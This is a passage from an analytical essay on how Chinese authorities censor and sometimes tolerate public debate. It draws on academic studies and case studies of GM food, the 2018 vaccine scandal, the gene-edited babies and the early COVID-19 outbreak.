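The studies disagree in large part because they measured different things. King and colleagues measured whether posts by ordinary users survived. Gallagher and Miller measured which users a company reported to the state, which it can do whether or not it deletes their posts. Tai and Fu compared articles from the same account, so their method could not show whether famous authors fare worse. The three results could all be true of one system, in which an event draws the censors' attention, they choose which articles to remove based on the details, and officials take an interest in an author based on the size of the author's following.

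Differences between platforms explain some of the rest. Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment on messages that WeChat users share with a limited circle and found that censors were as hostile to criticism of the government as to calls for collective action. This is surprising because a complaint that few people see should be less dangerous. But it is also less useful to the government as a public measure of discontent, so there may be less reason to leave it up.

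Long essays seem to be censored under different rules. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) used the leaked database of a website that had republished 144,280 essays by Chinese intellectuals between 2000 and 2020. State agencies had ordered the removal of 5,406 of them. Neither the author's influence nor the use of specific terms predicted removal. Censors objected to essays that contradicted basic national policies, the official version of history or the values the state promotes. They also banned 35 regular contributors outright and deleted even their essays on harmless subjects. Insulting one of the Party's supreme leaders raised the odds of such a ban about thirtyfold.

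That finding is hard to reconcile with the steamed-bun posts. The essayists wrote under their own names, which makes an insult more openly defiant. The timing probably matters too, because Xi had been president for only nine months when he visited the shop. Before the 2017 Party congress, WeChat blocked keyword combinations about Xi more often than others and kept them blocked longest. The tolerance of December 2013 may no longer exist.

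The one-child policy shows how much censorship of a subject can depend on the platform. On the blogs and forums that King and colleagues followed in 2011, people speculated about the end of the policy and called it brutal, and censors removed few of their posts. On the essay website, it was the most censored subject until the government reversed course. Deletion rates there peaked in 2008, when officials first hinted at reconsidering the policy; in 2013, when they began to relax it; and in 2018, when they merged the family planning commission into the health ministry's successor. On this evidence, intellectuals had less freedom to write about a policy while the state was changing it, apparently because officials wanted to control how the change looked.

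The evidence is only three peaks in one subject, and each year had other reasons for tighter control. Beijing hosted the Olympics in 2008, and Xi's new administration was taking control of the internet in 2013. Still, few other studies follow an officially reopened subject for so long, and the result runs against both what an optimist would expect and the Cornell project's theory that leaders loosen censorship to support popular reforms. That theory fit the case of air pollution, but retreating from the one-child policy raised the question of why the state had enforced it for thirty years.

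Companies play little part in these theories. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes state-owned enterprises and large private firms that press officials to suppress bad news about themselves, or pay media companies to drop it. If that is common, a debate about a product may end because a company wanted it to.

### Why a government might want some criticism

Peter Lorentzen, a political scientist then at Berkeley, approached the question with a mathematical model. An early version of the paper, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen 2009), argued that the central government may want a fairly free press for its own purposes. Many other writers treat press freedom under an authoritarian government as the outcome of a contest between journalists and officials. The published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), works out when the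 government would want a fairly free press.

Local officials hide their failures from the capital, but reporters can uncover them. In this argument, critical reporting helps because officials who expect exposure behave better, so local government improves and people have less to resent.

The risk is that each report also informs the public. People with a grievance usually do not rebel alone, but they may rebel after learning that people everywhere feel the same way. If discontent is widespread, a free press will reveal it and make a coordinated uprising easier.

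A government can get much of the gain at little risk by allowing some reports about lower officials and blocking the rest. How much it can safely allow depends on how much discontent there is to reveal. Even generous reporting uncovers only scattered problems when people are fairly content, but the same rules would expose trouble everywhere when tensions rise, so the government has to tighten them.

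In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, people will take to the streets if newspapers expose scandals in 20 or more of a country's 100 counties in a year. In a calm year, 25 counties have a scandal, so censors can let reporters expose 19 of them, or 76 percent. In a tense year, 60 counties have one. At the calm-year rate, newspapers would expose about 46, so censors have to cut the rate to 19 out of 60, or 32 percent.

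| | Calm year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with a scandal | 25 | 60 |
| Most that newspapers can safely expose | 19 | 19 |
| Chance that a given scandal comes out | 76% | 32% |

Suppose an official is offered a bribe worth half of what he would lose if exposed. He refuses it in the calm year, when the chance of exposure is above one-half, and takes it in the tense year, when the chance is below one-half. The press is therefore weakest as a check on officials when there is the most wrongdoing to report.

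The example depends on readers not knowing how much the censors hold back. If they knew that only 32 percent of scandals came out, they could divide 19 by 0.32 and get about 60. This may be one reason censors always delete discussion of censorship, as King and colleagues found, although Lorentzen did not build his model to explain that.

An extension of the model covers information the government cannot control. If social media exposed ten of the scandals regardless of censorship, newspapers could safely expose only nine more. The spread of the internet can therefore make the press less free, even if people know more overall.

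Studies of Weibo provide some support. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2015) concluded that the government regulates social media to balance threats to its stability against the value of information from below. Qiuqing Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 leaked directives and found that propaganda officials had over time banned fewer reports and guided more, though they applied this softer approach unevenly. Local leaders have more reason than central ones to hide bad news, as the model assumes.

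The model fits the earlier cases less well. The heaviest press restrictions of 2003 came as SARS was receding, when public fear was presumably falling too. The model can account for this if the leadership no longer needed the information, but then it can explain a restriction whether social tension is high or low. Without an independent measure of that tension, it is easier to use the model to explain a past restriction than to predict a new one.

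### Limits that nobody has drawn

Deletions show what censors removed but not how many people censored themselves, which researchers have to study by asking people. For their 2012 paper *Amplifying Silence*, Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid interviewed Chinese journalists and lawyers and found that uncertainty about the limits often led people to censor themselves. Since nobody could say exactly what was forbidden, people shared stories about colleagues who had got into trouble and drew lessons from them. Stern and Hassid call these stories "control parables", and listeners who draw the wrong lesson from one are usually too cautious.

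After the 2004 arrests at *Southern Metropolis Daily*, colleagues could not tell which of the paper's stories had provoked the arrests, so the safe response was to avoid anything similar to any of those stories.

Maria Repnikova's *Media Politics in China* (2017), based on interviews with journalists and officials, presents a more hopeful view of uncertainty about the rules. The critical journalists she met mostly saw themselves as helping the state govern better. They and the officials who supervised them improvised, testing what each side would accept. Vague rules gave reporters some room to do this, though officials kept the power to decide afterwards what the rules had been.

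King and colleagues found the same vagueness in the internet industry. Employees of social media firms, especially small firms without good connections, were unsure what the government required. The researchers thought the vagueness might be deliberate in some cases, because it is easier to keep people away from a limit when they don't know exactly where it is.

Self-censorship also makes every deletion rate quoted above harder to interpret. If frightened users stop writing the posts that censors used to remove, the rate falls and the censors appear more tolerant to outside observers.

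### What has changed since

The newest deletion data in these studies end in August 2020, and the experiment with planted posts is from 2013. Software now blocks far more posts before anyone can see them, so repeating the 2011 method would miss much of the censorship.

In the recent paper *Censoring the Small Stuff*, Yang suggests that censors now also remove material that has nothing to do with criticism or protest. Yang proposes that these deletions have made censorship seem normal to Chinese citizens, who therefore put up with it. People who often see harmless posts vanish have less reason to suspect a political motive when a sensitive one does. If Yang is right, collective action potential explains a smaller share of deletions than it did in 2011, although it may still explain the most urgent ones.

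Methods of information control have also widened. Talgatova (2026) reviews research on authoritarian governments and describes methods that include producing, selecting and steering information as well as blocking it, with platforms and other intermediaries carrying out some of this control. Researchers who only count deletions will miss cases where a platform shows a post to fewer people.

There are also fewer professional critics to study. The Ideas Letter's *China's Independent Media* describes today's independent voices as dispersed and no longer professional. The journalists Repnikova studied depended on experienced editors and on officials willing to deal with them, so her findings have probably become outdated faster than those about protest.

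### What each theory predicts about an opened debate

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a minister announces that rivers near chemical plants are unsafe and people start to argue about it.

If censors decide what to remove based on its potential for collective action, people can argue about rivers for years and be as rude as they like about the factories and the ministry. Deletions surge when residents march on a plant or a known organiser takes up the cause, and censors then remove posts praising the ministry along with the rest. After the surge, the argument can resume.

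Gueorguiev and Malesky's work implies that the ministry's invitation matters more. Critics are fairly safe while they respond to the ministry's request for comment, but they are at risk once it stops seeking comment, even if there are no street protests. The essay database suggests that the danger comes earlier. Deletions of serious writing would peak while the ministry is changing its policy, and would fall hardest on scholars whose arguments do not match the new policy.

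According to Gallagher and Miller, commentators with large followings get into trouble first, while users with few followers can go on complaining. Officials may start by inviting the commentator to a meeting. Tai and Fu would expect censors to leave up a post saying that rivers are filthy but delete one by the same author that names a plant, its manager and the date of a spill.

Lorentzen's model predicts that the government will let newspapers criticise factories and county officials, but will allow less criticism when people are more discontented about other things. A rise in unemployment could therefore reduce the debate allowed about river pollution, even if the debate itself had not changed.

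Stern and Hassid's findings suggest that a debate can end on no particular date. If a university disciplines one hydrologist without explaining why, for example, others may turn to safer subjects. Censors then have less to delete, and there may be no censorship order to leak.

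## 2013 to 2019: Genetically modified food, defective vaccines and gene-edited babies

Officials eventually agreed with the public that SARS, melamine and smog were dangerous, but the leadership wanted genetically modified (GM) food technology, which much of the public distrusted. Ordinary people could not see or measure the risks of GM food for themselves, and the same was true in two scandals in 2018, over defective vaccines and gene-edited babies. It therefore mattered a great deal which experts could speak and whether people believed them.

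### Xi's line on GM food

Chinese farmers have grown insect-resistant GM cotton since 1997. In 2009 the government approved two kinds of GM rice and one of maize, but Scientific American reported in 2014 that the government had never let farmers plant them because it feared strong opposition. In July 2013, 61 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering petitioned the country's leaders to start growing the rice. According to Caixin's *Gov't, Scientists Struggle to Root Out Opposition to GM Foods* (2013), the petitioners did not seek public support and kept their names secret. The public learned of the petition three months later, when one scientist mentioned it at a conference.

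Xi Jinping set out his position that December in a speech to the Central Rural Work Conference. According to *Xi Jinping endorses GMO technology* (2014), a post on Dim Sums, a blog about Chinese farming, he wanted China to be bold in research and careful in commercialisation, and to keep big foreign companies from controlling the market. The speech became public only when a Party publisher included it in a book on 25 September 2014, according to ISAAA's *Book Captures Chinese President's Views on GM* (2014). In the China Daily article *GM food faces hurdle of fears*, Wang (2014) took the speech as a sign that China would finally accept GM organisms.

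That was premature. The state kept paying for research, and MIT Technology Review expected it to have spent some $4 billion by 2020. But in 2014 the agriculture ministry stopped renewing research permits for teams working on GM soybeans and rice, according to Caixin's *Chinese State Newspapers Argue Over Genetically Modified Soybeans* (2018). Also in 2014, two people familiar with the matter told reporters that China had suspended import approval for a GM soybean, citing "low public acceptance". Scientists could quote the first half of Xi's formula, but officials who wanted to delay could just as easily quote the second, and opponents of GM food could quote what he had said about foreign companies.

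### The presenter and the science writer

The best-known opponent was Cui Yongyuan, a former presenter on state television. From September 2013 he quarrelled online with Fang Zhouzi, a biochemist turned science writer who defended GM food. Cui then travelled to the United States and made a 68-minute documentary. According to The World of Chinese (2020), it included interviews with scientists, consumers and activists, and an experiment in which birds supposedly refused GM seeds. Millions of people clicked on the film within days of its release in March 2014, during the legislature's annual session. Cui was a member of the advisory body that meets alongside the legislature, and he submitted proposals against GM food there.

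Chai Jing released "Under the Dome" at the same point in the political calendar a year later, and censors removed it within a week. Cui's film is not known to have been removed. Cui had looked in America for evidence that genetically modified food was dangerous, while Chai had traced pollution to China's own oil companies.

Surveys suggest that most of the loss of public confidence in GM food came before the film, although The World of Chinese wrote that the film seemed to turn public sentiment firmly against it. *From Mind to Mouth*, a study of how Chinese people communicate about GM food, cites a national survey in which the share who thought it safe fell from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012. The study attributes this fall to the quarrel and the film, but both came later.

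*Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* may come closer to the cause. It compares a survey of 1,416 people in 2007 and 2008 with one of 1,759 people in 2010. Opposition rose only modestly, from 26.2 to 32.1 percent, but the share who said they would follow the government's recommendation fell from 28.2 to 15.2 percent. The melamine scandal broke in September 2008. The surveys can't show that it caused the fall, but parents had just learned that official assurances about formula were unreliable.

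Later surveys found more hostility. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) surveyed consumers in every province and found that 11.9 percent viewed GM food positively, 41.4 percent neutrally and 46.7 percent negatively. Only 11.7 percent said they understood the basic principles, and 69.3 percent got their information from the internet. *The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,730 people in 2015 and 2016, including farmers, journalists and local agricultural officials. People with little confidence in the government were less willing to accept GM food. About 60 percent of respondents did not know that they usually bought products containing it.

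### Why the hostility lasted

The leadership could tolerate this hostility because it did not need to change people's minds. China imported GM soybeans, many of them for cooking oil, and most shoppers bought the products without knowing they were GM. The leadership would have needed public consent only to grow GM staple crops in China, and Xi's call for caution had made that easy to postpone.

Censors also had little collective action to worry about, because most opponents of GM food only avoided buying it. And opponents could present their position as patriotic, because the biggest seed companies were American and European.

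Scientists had better access to the leadership than to the public. A 2023 study, *Public Discourse of Genetically Modified Organisms in China*, found that social media users reposted and agreed more when a post mentioned risks, which gave Cui an advantage that research funding could not offset. In *How issue entrepreneurs shape public discourse of controversial science*, Chen and Jin analysed 40,101 items from the question-and-answer site Zhihu to see how celebrities and scientists shaped the argument between 2014 and 2019. People could still change their minds. Yan Jin, an economist at Wageningen University, studied the debate on Weibo from 2013 to 2020 and found that more members of the public posted in favour of GM organisms in the later years.

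The first known restriction dates from 5 March 2018, nearly three and a half years after the publication of Xi's speech. China Digital Times' *Minireview* (2019) describes instructions that propaganda officials in Henan province gave by telephone during the legislature's session. They told media not to "hype" subjects including taxes, genetic modification and the blue skies over the meetings. The order covered one province in the most sensitive fortnight of the year and may have meant little beyond that. That October, state newspapers were arguing publicly with each other over GM soybeans. This debate went longer without a known restriction than any other described so far, although few orders leaked in these years.

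The policy eventually changed because the leadership's priorities shifted. In December 2020 an economic conference of top leaders resolved to tackle problems with seeds and farmland, partly through the "orderly promotion" of new applications. Caixin's *China signals more support for genetically modified crops to ensure food supplies* (2021) described an agriculture official's remarks the next month as another sign that China was preparing to rely more on GM crops. Companies received the first licences to sell GM maize and soybean seed at the end of 2023, fourteen years after the 2009 approvals. Public hostility had delayed planting for much of that time but did not prevent it.

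### The vaccine king

In mid-July 2018 the drug regulator announced that it had halted production of a rabies vaccine at Changchun Changsheng, a large manufacturer in the north-east, after finding fabricated records. The regulator said none of the faulty rabies vaccine had left the factory. But the company had also sold about 250,000 substandard doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The Lancet's *Vaccine scandal and confidence crisis in China* (2018) reports that 215,184 children received them.

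For six days the news attracted only modest attention. Then, on Saturday 21 July, a WeChat account run by former journalists published an article called "King of Vaccines". Most of its content was already public. The China Project's *Yet another vaccine scandal punctures public trust in safety* (2018) explains that the article connected the people running Changsheng to the makers of many other common vaccines, and reminded parents that children were being given these vaccines every day. The article named a company, its owners and its products, the kind of specific terms that Tai and Fu later found in censored WeChat articles.

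Sixth Tone reported that the article had passed 100,000 views, the highest number WeChat displays, and was gone by Sunday afternoon. China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* puts the total at more than five million views. After the article was deleted, readers circulated copies and stored one on a blockchain, where a censor can't easily remove it. Mentions of "Changsheng" on WeChat reached nearly 100 million on Sunday, 2,500 percent more than the day before.

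AFP's *Censors jump into action as China's latest vaccine scandal ignites* (2018) describes censors deleting posts that same day while state media attacked local regulators. *People's Daily* told the regulators to investigate quickly and calm the public. State television reported that the office responsible for Changsheng had hung up on journalists. At 11 p.m. the central government's website published a statement by Premier Li Keqiang, who said that the case had crossed a moral line and the public must have a clear explanation. On Monday Xi, visiting Rwanda, called the case "terrible and shocking", according to a report quoted by China Digital Times.

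Censors then seemed to relax, according to a Reuters analysis by Jourdan and Li. Users looked into the chairwoman's past, and police detained her and 14 others. South China Morning Post's *China censors social media posts about vaccine scandal, monitor says* cites Weiboscope data showing that blocking peaked on the Sunday, before Xi spoke, at 63 of every 10,000 posts by the accounts it followed, compared with 53 during a vaccine scandal in 2016. King-wa Fu said that people could mostly mention the case and share information about it. One deleted post demanded that the regulators resign, and another said the scandal would help people understand why Hong Kong and Macau rejected the mainland's system.

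The more open period was very short. A reporter in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post of an order banning coverage starting Tuesday 24 July, the day after Xi's statement. A milder order dated 25 July, published by China Digital Times, limited websites' front pages to official copy and banned special sections and links to similar stories from the past. The ban on links matters because this was the third vaccine crisis since 2010, and reminders of the earlier ones would have made Changsheng look less like a single bad company.

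Xi's endorsement had therefore protected discussion of the vaccines for only a day or two, much less time than his remarks on GM food had protected that debate. This is probably because he had described a GM food policy with two parts and left others to argue over the balance, whereas on vaccines he had given his judgment and promised an investigation, so further reporting could only agree with him or get ahead of the investigators. Even agreeing with him was not always safe. Quartz's *Chinese state media outlets also get censored on WeChat* found that a Xinhua article about the official investigation had disappeared from the platform, for reasons nobody could establish.

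Parents who tried to act on their anger fared worse. Radio Free Asia reported on 25 July that officials had intercepted some who were travelling to Beijing to petition. Human Rights Watch's *Vaccine safety China requires releasing lawyers free press* (2018) describes an earlier case in Henan, where a family wrote to the government after a child fell ill following vaccination in 2015. The authorities detained the father for four months, and the grandmother received a two-year prison sentence for "provoking trouble", much the same offence as in Zhao Lianhai's case.

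Independent medical experts are almost absent from accounts of that week. An earlier case suggests that this was partly because a medical qualification gave little protection to someone who criticised a named product before the regulator did. A Guangzhou doctor had spent three months in detention for questioning whether a popular medicinal liquor was safe and effective, and in May 2018 censors ordered the deletion of an article about what this had done to his mental health.

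### What the vaccine law allows

The scandal led to a new law in less than a year. NPC Observer's *Vaccine Administration Law* records that the State Council published a draft for comment in November 2018 and that the legislature's standing committee passed the law on 29 June 2019, by 170 votes to none with one abstention. The English text, China Daily's *Vaccine Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), sets fines for the worst offences at 15 to 50 times the value of the vaccines and requires companies to publish their recalls, inspections and punishments.

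Its rules on speech follow the pattern of the 2009 Food Safety Law. Under Article 12, in China Daily's text, the news media are to supervise illegal conduct "through public opinions", but their reports must be scientific and objective. Article 76 reserves the release of vaccine risk warnings and information about major accidents for the national authorities, and anyone else needs authorisation. Article 77 provides substantial rewards for employees who report serious offences at their own workplace.

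A technician who finds that a factory has been changing the dates on its batches gets a reward if he tells the regulator and turns out to be right. If he tells a newspaper instead, Article 12 allows the newspaper to report the offence, but a headline telling parents to avoid the vaccine could break Article 76. Jiemian, a Shanghai news outlet, reported that an employee had prompted the investigation of Changsheng, so the law encourages a channel that had already worked. "King of Vaccines" had also worked, by making the investigation impossible to ignore, but the law offers nothing to bloggers who publish similar posts.

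By the end of 2018 Beijing's internet regulator had closed 110,000 self-published accounts and deleted 496,000 of their articles, according to Sixth Tone. The campaign officially targeted irregular accounts and inappropriate content. There is no evidence that the vaccine article prompted it, but it affected the kind of outlet that had made the scandal national news.

### Praise for He Jiankui, then condemnation

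He Jiankui, a biologist at a university in Shenzhen, announced on 25 November 2018 that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable the gene CCR5 in the embryos of twin girls. HIV normally needs the protein made by that gene to enter a cell. Critics said the edit was medically unnecessary and might have harmed other genes. Any change to an embryo can also pass to later generations.

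At 10:51 the next morning, the Shenzhen channel of *People's Daily* Online called the births a "historic breakthrough". China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* (2018) found that several major news sites republished the story before *People's Daily* Online removed it, but a copy survived on The Paper. Zhang Xianfeng, the editor of a magazine on higher education, suspected that the first outlets had planned their coverage with He Jiankui, because an international conference on gene editing was to open the following day. Four days later, users found a 2017 programme in which state television had celebrated He Jiankui. Teng's *Found CCTV's glowing 2017 coverage of gene editing pariah He Jiankui* (2018) reports that the Weibo post linking to the programme has also disappeared.

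More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment on the day the praise appeared. In *Have gene-edited babies been born in China*, a report for the state broadcaster's English-language channel, Gong (2018) quoted their statement calling it "madness" and acknowledged that *People's Daily* had deleted its story. He Jiankui's university disowned the work that evening, and health officials ordered an investigation. The scientists therefore spoke before the government had reached a verdict, or at least before it had published one. On 27 November *Science and Technology Daily*, an official newspaper, complained that both He Jiankui and the authorities responsible for approvals had released too little information.

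This is the best evidence in the three disputes that experts could speak freely, but it was an easy case. They were defending the reputation of Chinese science against one man whom no official wanted to be seen supporting. They could also publish abroad, as some did in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*. It is less certain that they could have pressed as hard on who had supervised and praised him. The education ministry asked universities and their hospitals for a "low-key" review of their own gene research, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese education ministry calls on universities and hospitals for 'low-key' review*.

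Ordinary users could still discuss the gene-edited babies to some extent. On Weibo some said that pioneers always come under attack, while others, quoted by Koetse, pitied the twins as "guinea pigs". *Before and after the Chinese gene-edited human babies* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2021) analysed 2,074 Weibo posts and found that many different kinds of people had helped to shape the discussion. WeChat was more restrictive. *Censored on WeChat* (Wang and Fan, 2019) followed more than 4,000 public accounts in 2018 and listed both the gene-edited babies and the Changsheng vaccines among the year's ten most sensitive topics. Roughly 11,000 articles on all subjects disappeared. According to the notices left in their place, publishers deleted 8,092 themselves and 2,950 were removed for violating the law. Some of those publishers had presumably been warned, but a count of official deletions would miss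 most such cases.

The government first responded with administrative orders. DW's *China stops research into gene-editing after 'CRISPR baby'* (2018) reported a temporary stop to all research on editing human genes, but the headline of Xinhua's report said only that the people involved had to suspend their work. Investigators in Guangdong concluded that He had deliberately evaded supervision, which blamed him and largely spared the supervisors. A year after his announcement, the Associated Press could not find out what had happened to him. He went to prison for three years, according to Trivium China's *Technology should be ethical*, and an amendment to the criminal law that took effect in 2021 made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime.

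## 2020 to 2022: COVID-19 and the argument over zero-COVID

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, began treating patients for a pneumonia they could not identify, which turned out to be COVID-19. Over the next three years people in China argued about whether officials had hidden the outbreak and about zero-COVID, the policy of trying to stop every chain of infection. Xi Jinping himself opened discussion of a possible cover-up on 20 January 2020, but two weeks later he was telling officials to bring that discussion under control. He never opened discussion of zero-COVID, and until the government dropped the policy in December 2022, people who questioned it risked losing their social media accounts or being detained.

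### The first reprimands

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, a director at Wuhan Central Hospital, posted information about the illness on WeChat, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, privately warned fellow doctors. The same day the city's health commission forbade medical workers to release anything about the outbreak, according to a leaked document cited in Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020). The hospital reprimanded Ai. On 1 January Wuhan police announced on Weibo that they had summoned eight people over "rumours". Two days later they had Li sign a letter saying he had made "false comments" and severely disturbed the social order.

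Internet companies had already started blocking the subject. The live-streaming app YY stores its list of banned words inside the software, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had reverse-engineered the app and checked the list every hour since February 2015. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports 45 new entries on 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan first told the public about the cases. They included "unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "SARS variation" and "Wuhan Health Committee". According to the leaked files from Hangzhou that ProPublica described, the internet regulator told news sites in the first week of January to use only official material and not to compare the illness with SARS.

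Some people doubted the official figures. Wuhan reported no new cases from 11 to 17 January, while Hubei's provincial legislature was in session, and then announced four on 18 January. *Public Sentiment on Chinese Social Media during the Emergence of COVID-19* (Lu, Pan and Xu, 2021) found a burst of criticism of the city government on Weibo that day. One user asked why Wuhan had not announced the cases on 15 January, when the patients were already receiving treatment.

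### The opening of 20 January

On 20 January the state news agency published an instruction from Xi. In the official Chinese text, he tells officials to put people's lives and health first, release information about the epidemic promptly, strengthen public opinion guidance, and make sure everyone has a peaceful Spring Festival. The same day Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist famous for his work on SARS who led the government's expert group, confirmed in the media that the virus passed from person to person. Discussion on Weibo, which had been slight until then, rose sharply that day and again on 23 January, when the central government sealed off Wuhan.

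Reporters from *Caixin* and other commercial outlets went to Wuhan and wrote about overcrowded hospitals, missing test kits and infected staff. *Caixin* interviewed Li Wenliang, by then a patient himself, who said that a healthy society should not have only one voice. On 27 January the city's mayor told state television that a local government could release information about an epidemic only after higher levels had authorised it. His account of the law was accurate, but he was also blaming higher levels of government, which local officials almost never do in public. The next day the country's highest court published a commentary criticising the police for how they had treated the eight people and arguing that the public might have worn masks and stayed away from the market if they had believed the "rumour".

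This debate was broader than the one in the press in 2003, and it included the question of who had silenced the doctors. But it gave ordinary users little protection. While the court's commentary was circulating, police elsewhere were still punishing people for the same offence. Citizen Lab cites an announcement of 254 cases of citizens penalised for spreading rumours between 22 and 28 January.

### The meeting of 3 February

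On 3 February Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee that the central leadership's judgments about the epidemic had all been accurate and its measures timely. In the Party journal Qiushi's own translation, *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020), he asked officials to increase "government transparency" and keep the public "well-informed". In the blunter Chinese version, he tells officials to keep a firm grip on public opinion as a whole (把控好整体舆论) where the English has the well-informed public. The phrase translated as "government transparency" (显政) means displaying what the government is doing. In both versions he asks officials to face existing problems, answer people's concerns, and deal with anyone who uses the epidemic to spread rumours and cause trouble.

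Two days later the CAC warned that it would punish websites, platforms and accounts for "harmful" content and for "spreading fear". It named Sina Weibo, Tencent (which owns WeChat) and ByteDance, and said it would inspect them.

The opening lasted between two and eight days for ordinary users. For the press, it lasted 14 days counting to Xi's speech, or 16 counting to the CAC's public warning. Fourteen days is the fairer figure to compare with the other cases, because some of the people police punished in January may really have been spreading falsehoods. It is longer than the five days between the dismissals of April 2003 and the new propaganda line on SARS, and much longer than the day or two after Xi's comment on the Changsheng vaccines.

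### The night Li Wenliang died

Li died of COVID-19 early on 7 February, aged 33. Weibo users mourned him with the hashtag #wewantfreedomofspeech#. According to the Hangzhou files, the internet regulator told news sites not to send alerts about his death. It also told platforms to gradually remove his name from their lists of popular topics, so that readers would be less likely to notice.

Lu and colleagues measured how the anger spread upwards. Their main dataset held 4.3 million original Weibo posts from December 2019 to February 2020, of which about 3.1 million concerned the epidemic. Research assistants labelled about 10,500 posts from this dataset and a smaller one, and the researchers used the labels to train a language model to classify the rest. Of the posts on the epidemic, 6.4 percent expressed criticism and 8.1 percent expressed support. The most frequent target of criticism was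 the Chinese public, for going out without masks, eating wild animals or shunning people from Wuhan. Local governments were the second most frequent target.

To separate criticism of local governments from criticism of the central government, the researchers read a sample of 200 critical posts from each of the two busiest days. On 23 January, when Wuhan closed, 18 percent criticised local governments and 3 percent the central government. On 7 February the figures were 25 and 11 percent. The rise in criticism of the central government is unusual because surveys in China have consistently found more trust in the centre than in local officials. The numbers are small (six posts on the first day and 22 on the second), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Among 200 supportive posts from each day, the share praising the central government fell from 22 to 9 percent, below the share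 praising local governments. People were now complaining about censorship itself, which is a central policy, so the usual defence of blaming local officials did not address their complaint.

After 7 February, support for the government rose again and criticism fell. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the virus was receding, state accounts were posting more praise, or officials had organised people to post it.

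The authorities then rehabilitated Li. On 19 March, investigators sent to Wuhan by the Party's top anti-corruption body found that the police had acted improperly. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. On 2 April Hubei declared Li a martyr, the highest honour for someone who dies serving the state. Three days later Citizen Lab found that WeChat was blocking messages that combined his name with "martyrs", "Xinhua News Agency" and an abbreviation for the Party. People could honour him as a devoted doctor, but it remained risky to say what he had been punished for and by whom.

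### What WeChat would not deliver

WeChat keeps its list of banned words on its own servers, so outsiders can't download it. Citizen Lab tested the filter by setting up a group chat with three accounts, one registered to a mainland Chinese number and two to Canadian numbers. A program used one of the Canadian accounts to send news articles to the group. If an article failed to reach the Chinese account, the program cut it down to the shortest set of words that still triggered the block. Most blocks required several words together. A user could write "Xi Jinping" or "epidemic spread", but a message that contained both was blocked.

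Between 1 January and 15 February 2020 the researchers found 516 blocked combinations about the epidemic.

| Subject | Blocked combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central leaders | 192 | Xi Jinping + epidemic spread |
| Government bodies and policies | 138 | Local authorities + epidemic + central + cover-up |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau | 99 | Masks + Taiwan + export + country |
| Speculation about the outbreak | 38 | Wuhan pneumonia epidemic out of control |
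| Facts about the disease | 23 | Wuhan + happens + people-to-people transmission + virus |
| Li Wenliang | 19 | Coronavirus + people-to-people transmission + Li Wenliang |
| Collective action | 7 | Wuhan + five demands |

(The phrase about an epidemic "out of control" contains 失控, the word that officials now use for AI loss of control.)

Xi appears in 87 percent of the keyword combinations about central leaders that WeChat blocked, and many of these are neutral. Other blocked combinations concern policies that state media had already reported, such as the lockdown. WeChat even blocked a phrase from a foreign ministry briefing in which the spokeswoman said China had notified the United States 30 times since 3 January. The phrase became sensitive when readers noticed that the government had told the United States about the outbreak more than two weeks before it told the Chinese public.

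The researchers found 132 of the combinations in January and 384 in the first half of February. The increase fits the tightening after 3 February, although the virus was also in the news far more by then. The small number for collective action is weak evidence against the theory of King and colleagues that censors care most about gatherings, because the test articles came from news sites, with state media the largest source, and such articles seldom contain calls to protest.

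*Censored Contagion* suggests that the company may have blocked the neutral and factual items out of caution. The blocks also kept changing. Citizen Lab researcher Lotus Ruan said in the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* that some lasted a few days and others months. By 14 May the follow-up tests had found 2,174 blocked keywords, and their subjects had shifted with the news, first to quarrels with Europe and then to the United States.

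On Weibo, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found little deletion. They checked a second dataset, which a program had collected before censors could act, and found that Weibo had removed only 27 of 11,901 posts critical of the government, or 0.23 percent. That is about one-fortieth of the rate King and colleagues found for policy debates in 2011. The low figure is good evidence that Weibo carried out no mass deletion of critical posts that had already appeared. It doesn't show that the censors had become tolerant, because the dataset excludes posts that a filter stopped before publication, and about half the accounts in it were verified ones, many of them belonging to government offices and state media.

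### Reporters without a press card

Several people, some of whom had travelled to Wuhan, used their phones to record what they saw in the city and posted it. Chen Qiushi, a lawyer, disappeared on 6 February 2020. Police took away Fang Bin, a clothing trader who had filmed body bags outside a hospital, on 9 February, and Li Zehua, a former state television presenter, on 26 February. Li Zehua reappeared after two months and Chen after about twenty months. Fang spent three years in prison.

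Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, arrived in Wuhan in February and posted about the detention of independent reporters and the harassment of patients' families. Police took her from a guesthouse there on 14 May. According to a letter from UN human rights experts, prosecutors accused her of "maliciously stirring up the Wuhan epidemic situation". She went on hunger strike, and her jailers shackled her and fed her through a tube in her nose. She was in a wheelchair on 28 December 2020 when a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the charge that courts had used against the melamine campaigner Zhao Lianhai.

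Journalists at registered outlets had articles deleted instead. On 10 March, the day Xi first visited Wuhan during the epidemic, the magazine *Renwu* published an interview with Ai Fen, who said she regretted not having spoken more loudly. Censors deleted it within hours, and readers reposted it in emoji, Morse code and backwards text to get past the filters. In a speech in Wuhan that day, Xi told officials to be understanding when people who had been shut in for so long sometimes vented their feelings. Ai, however, was adding facts about January rather than venting.

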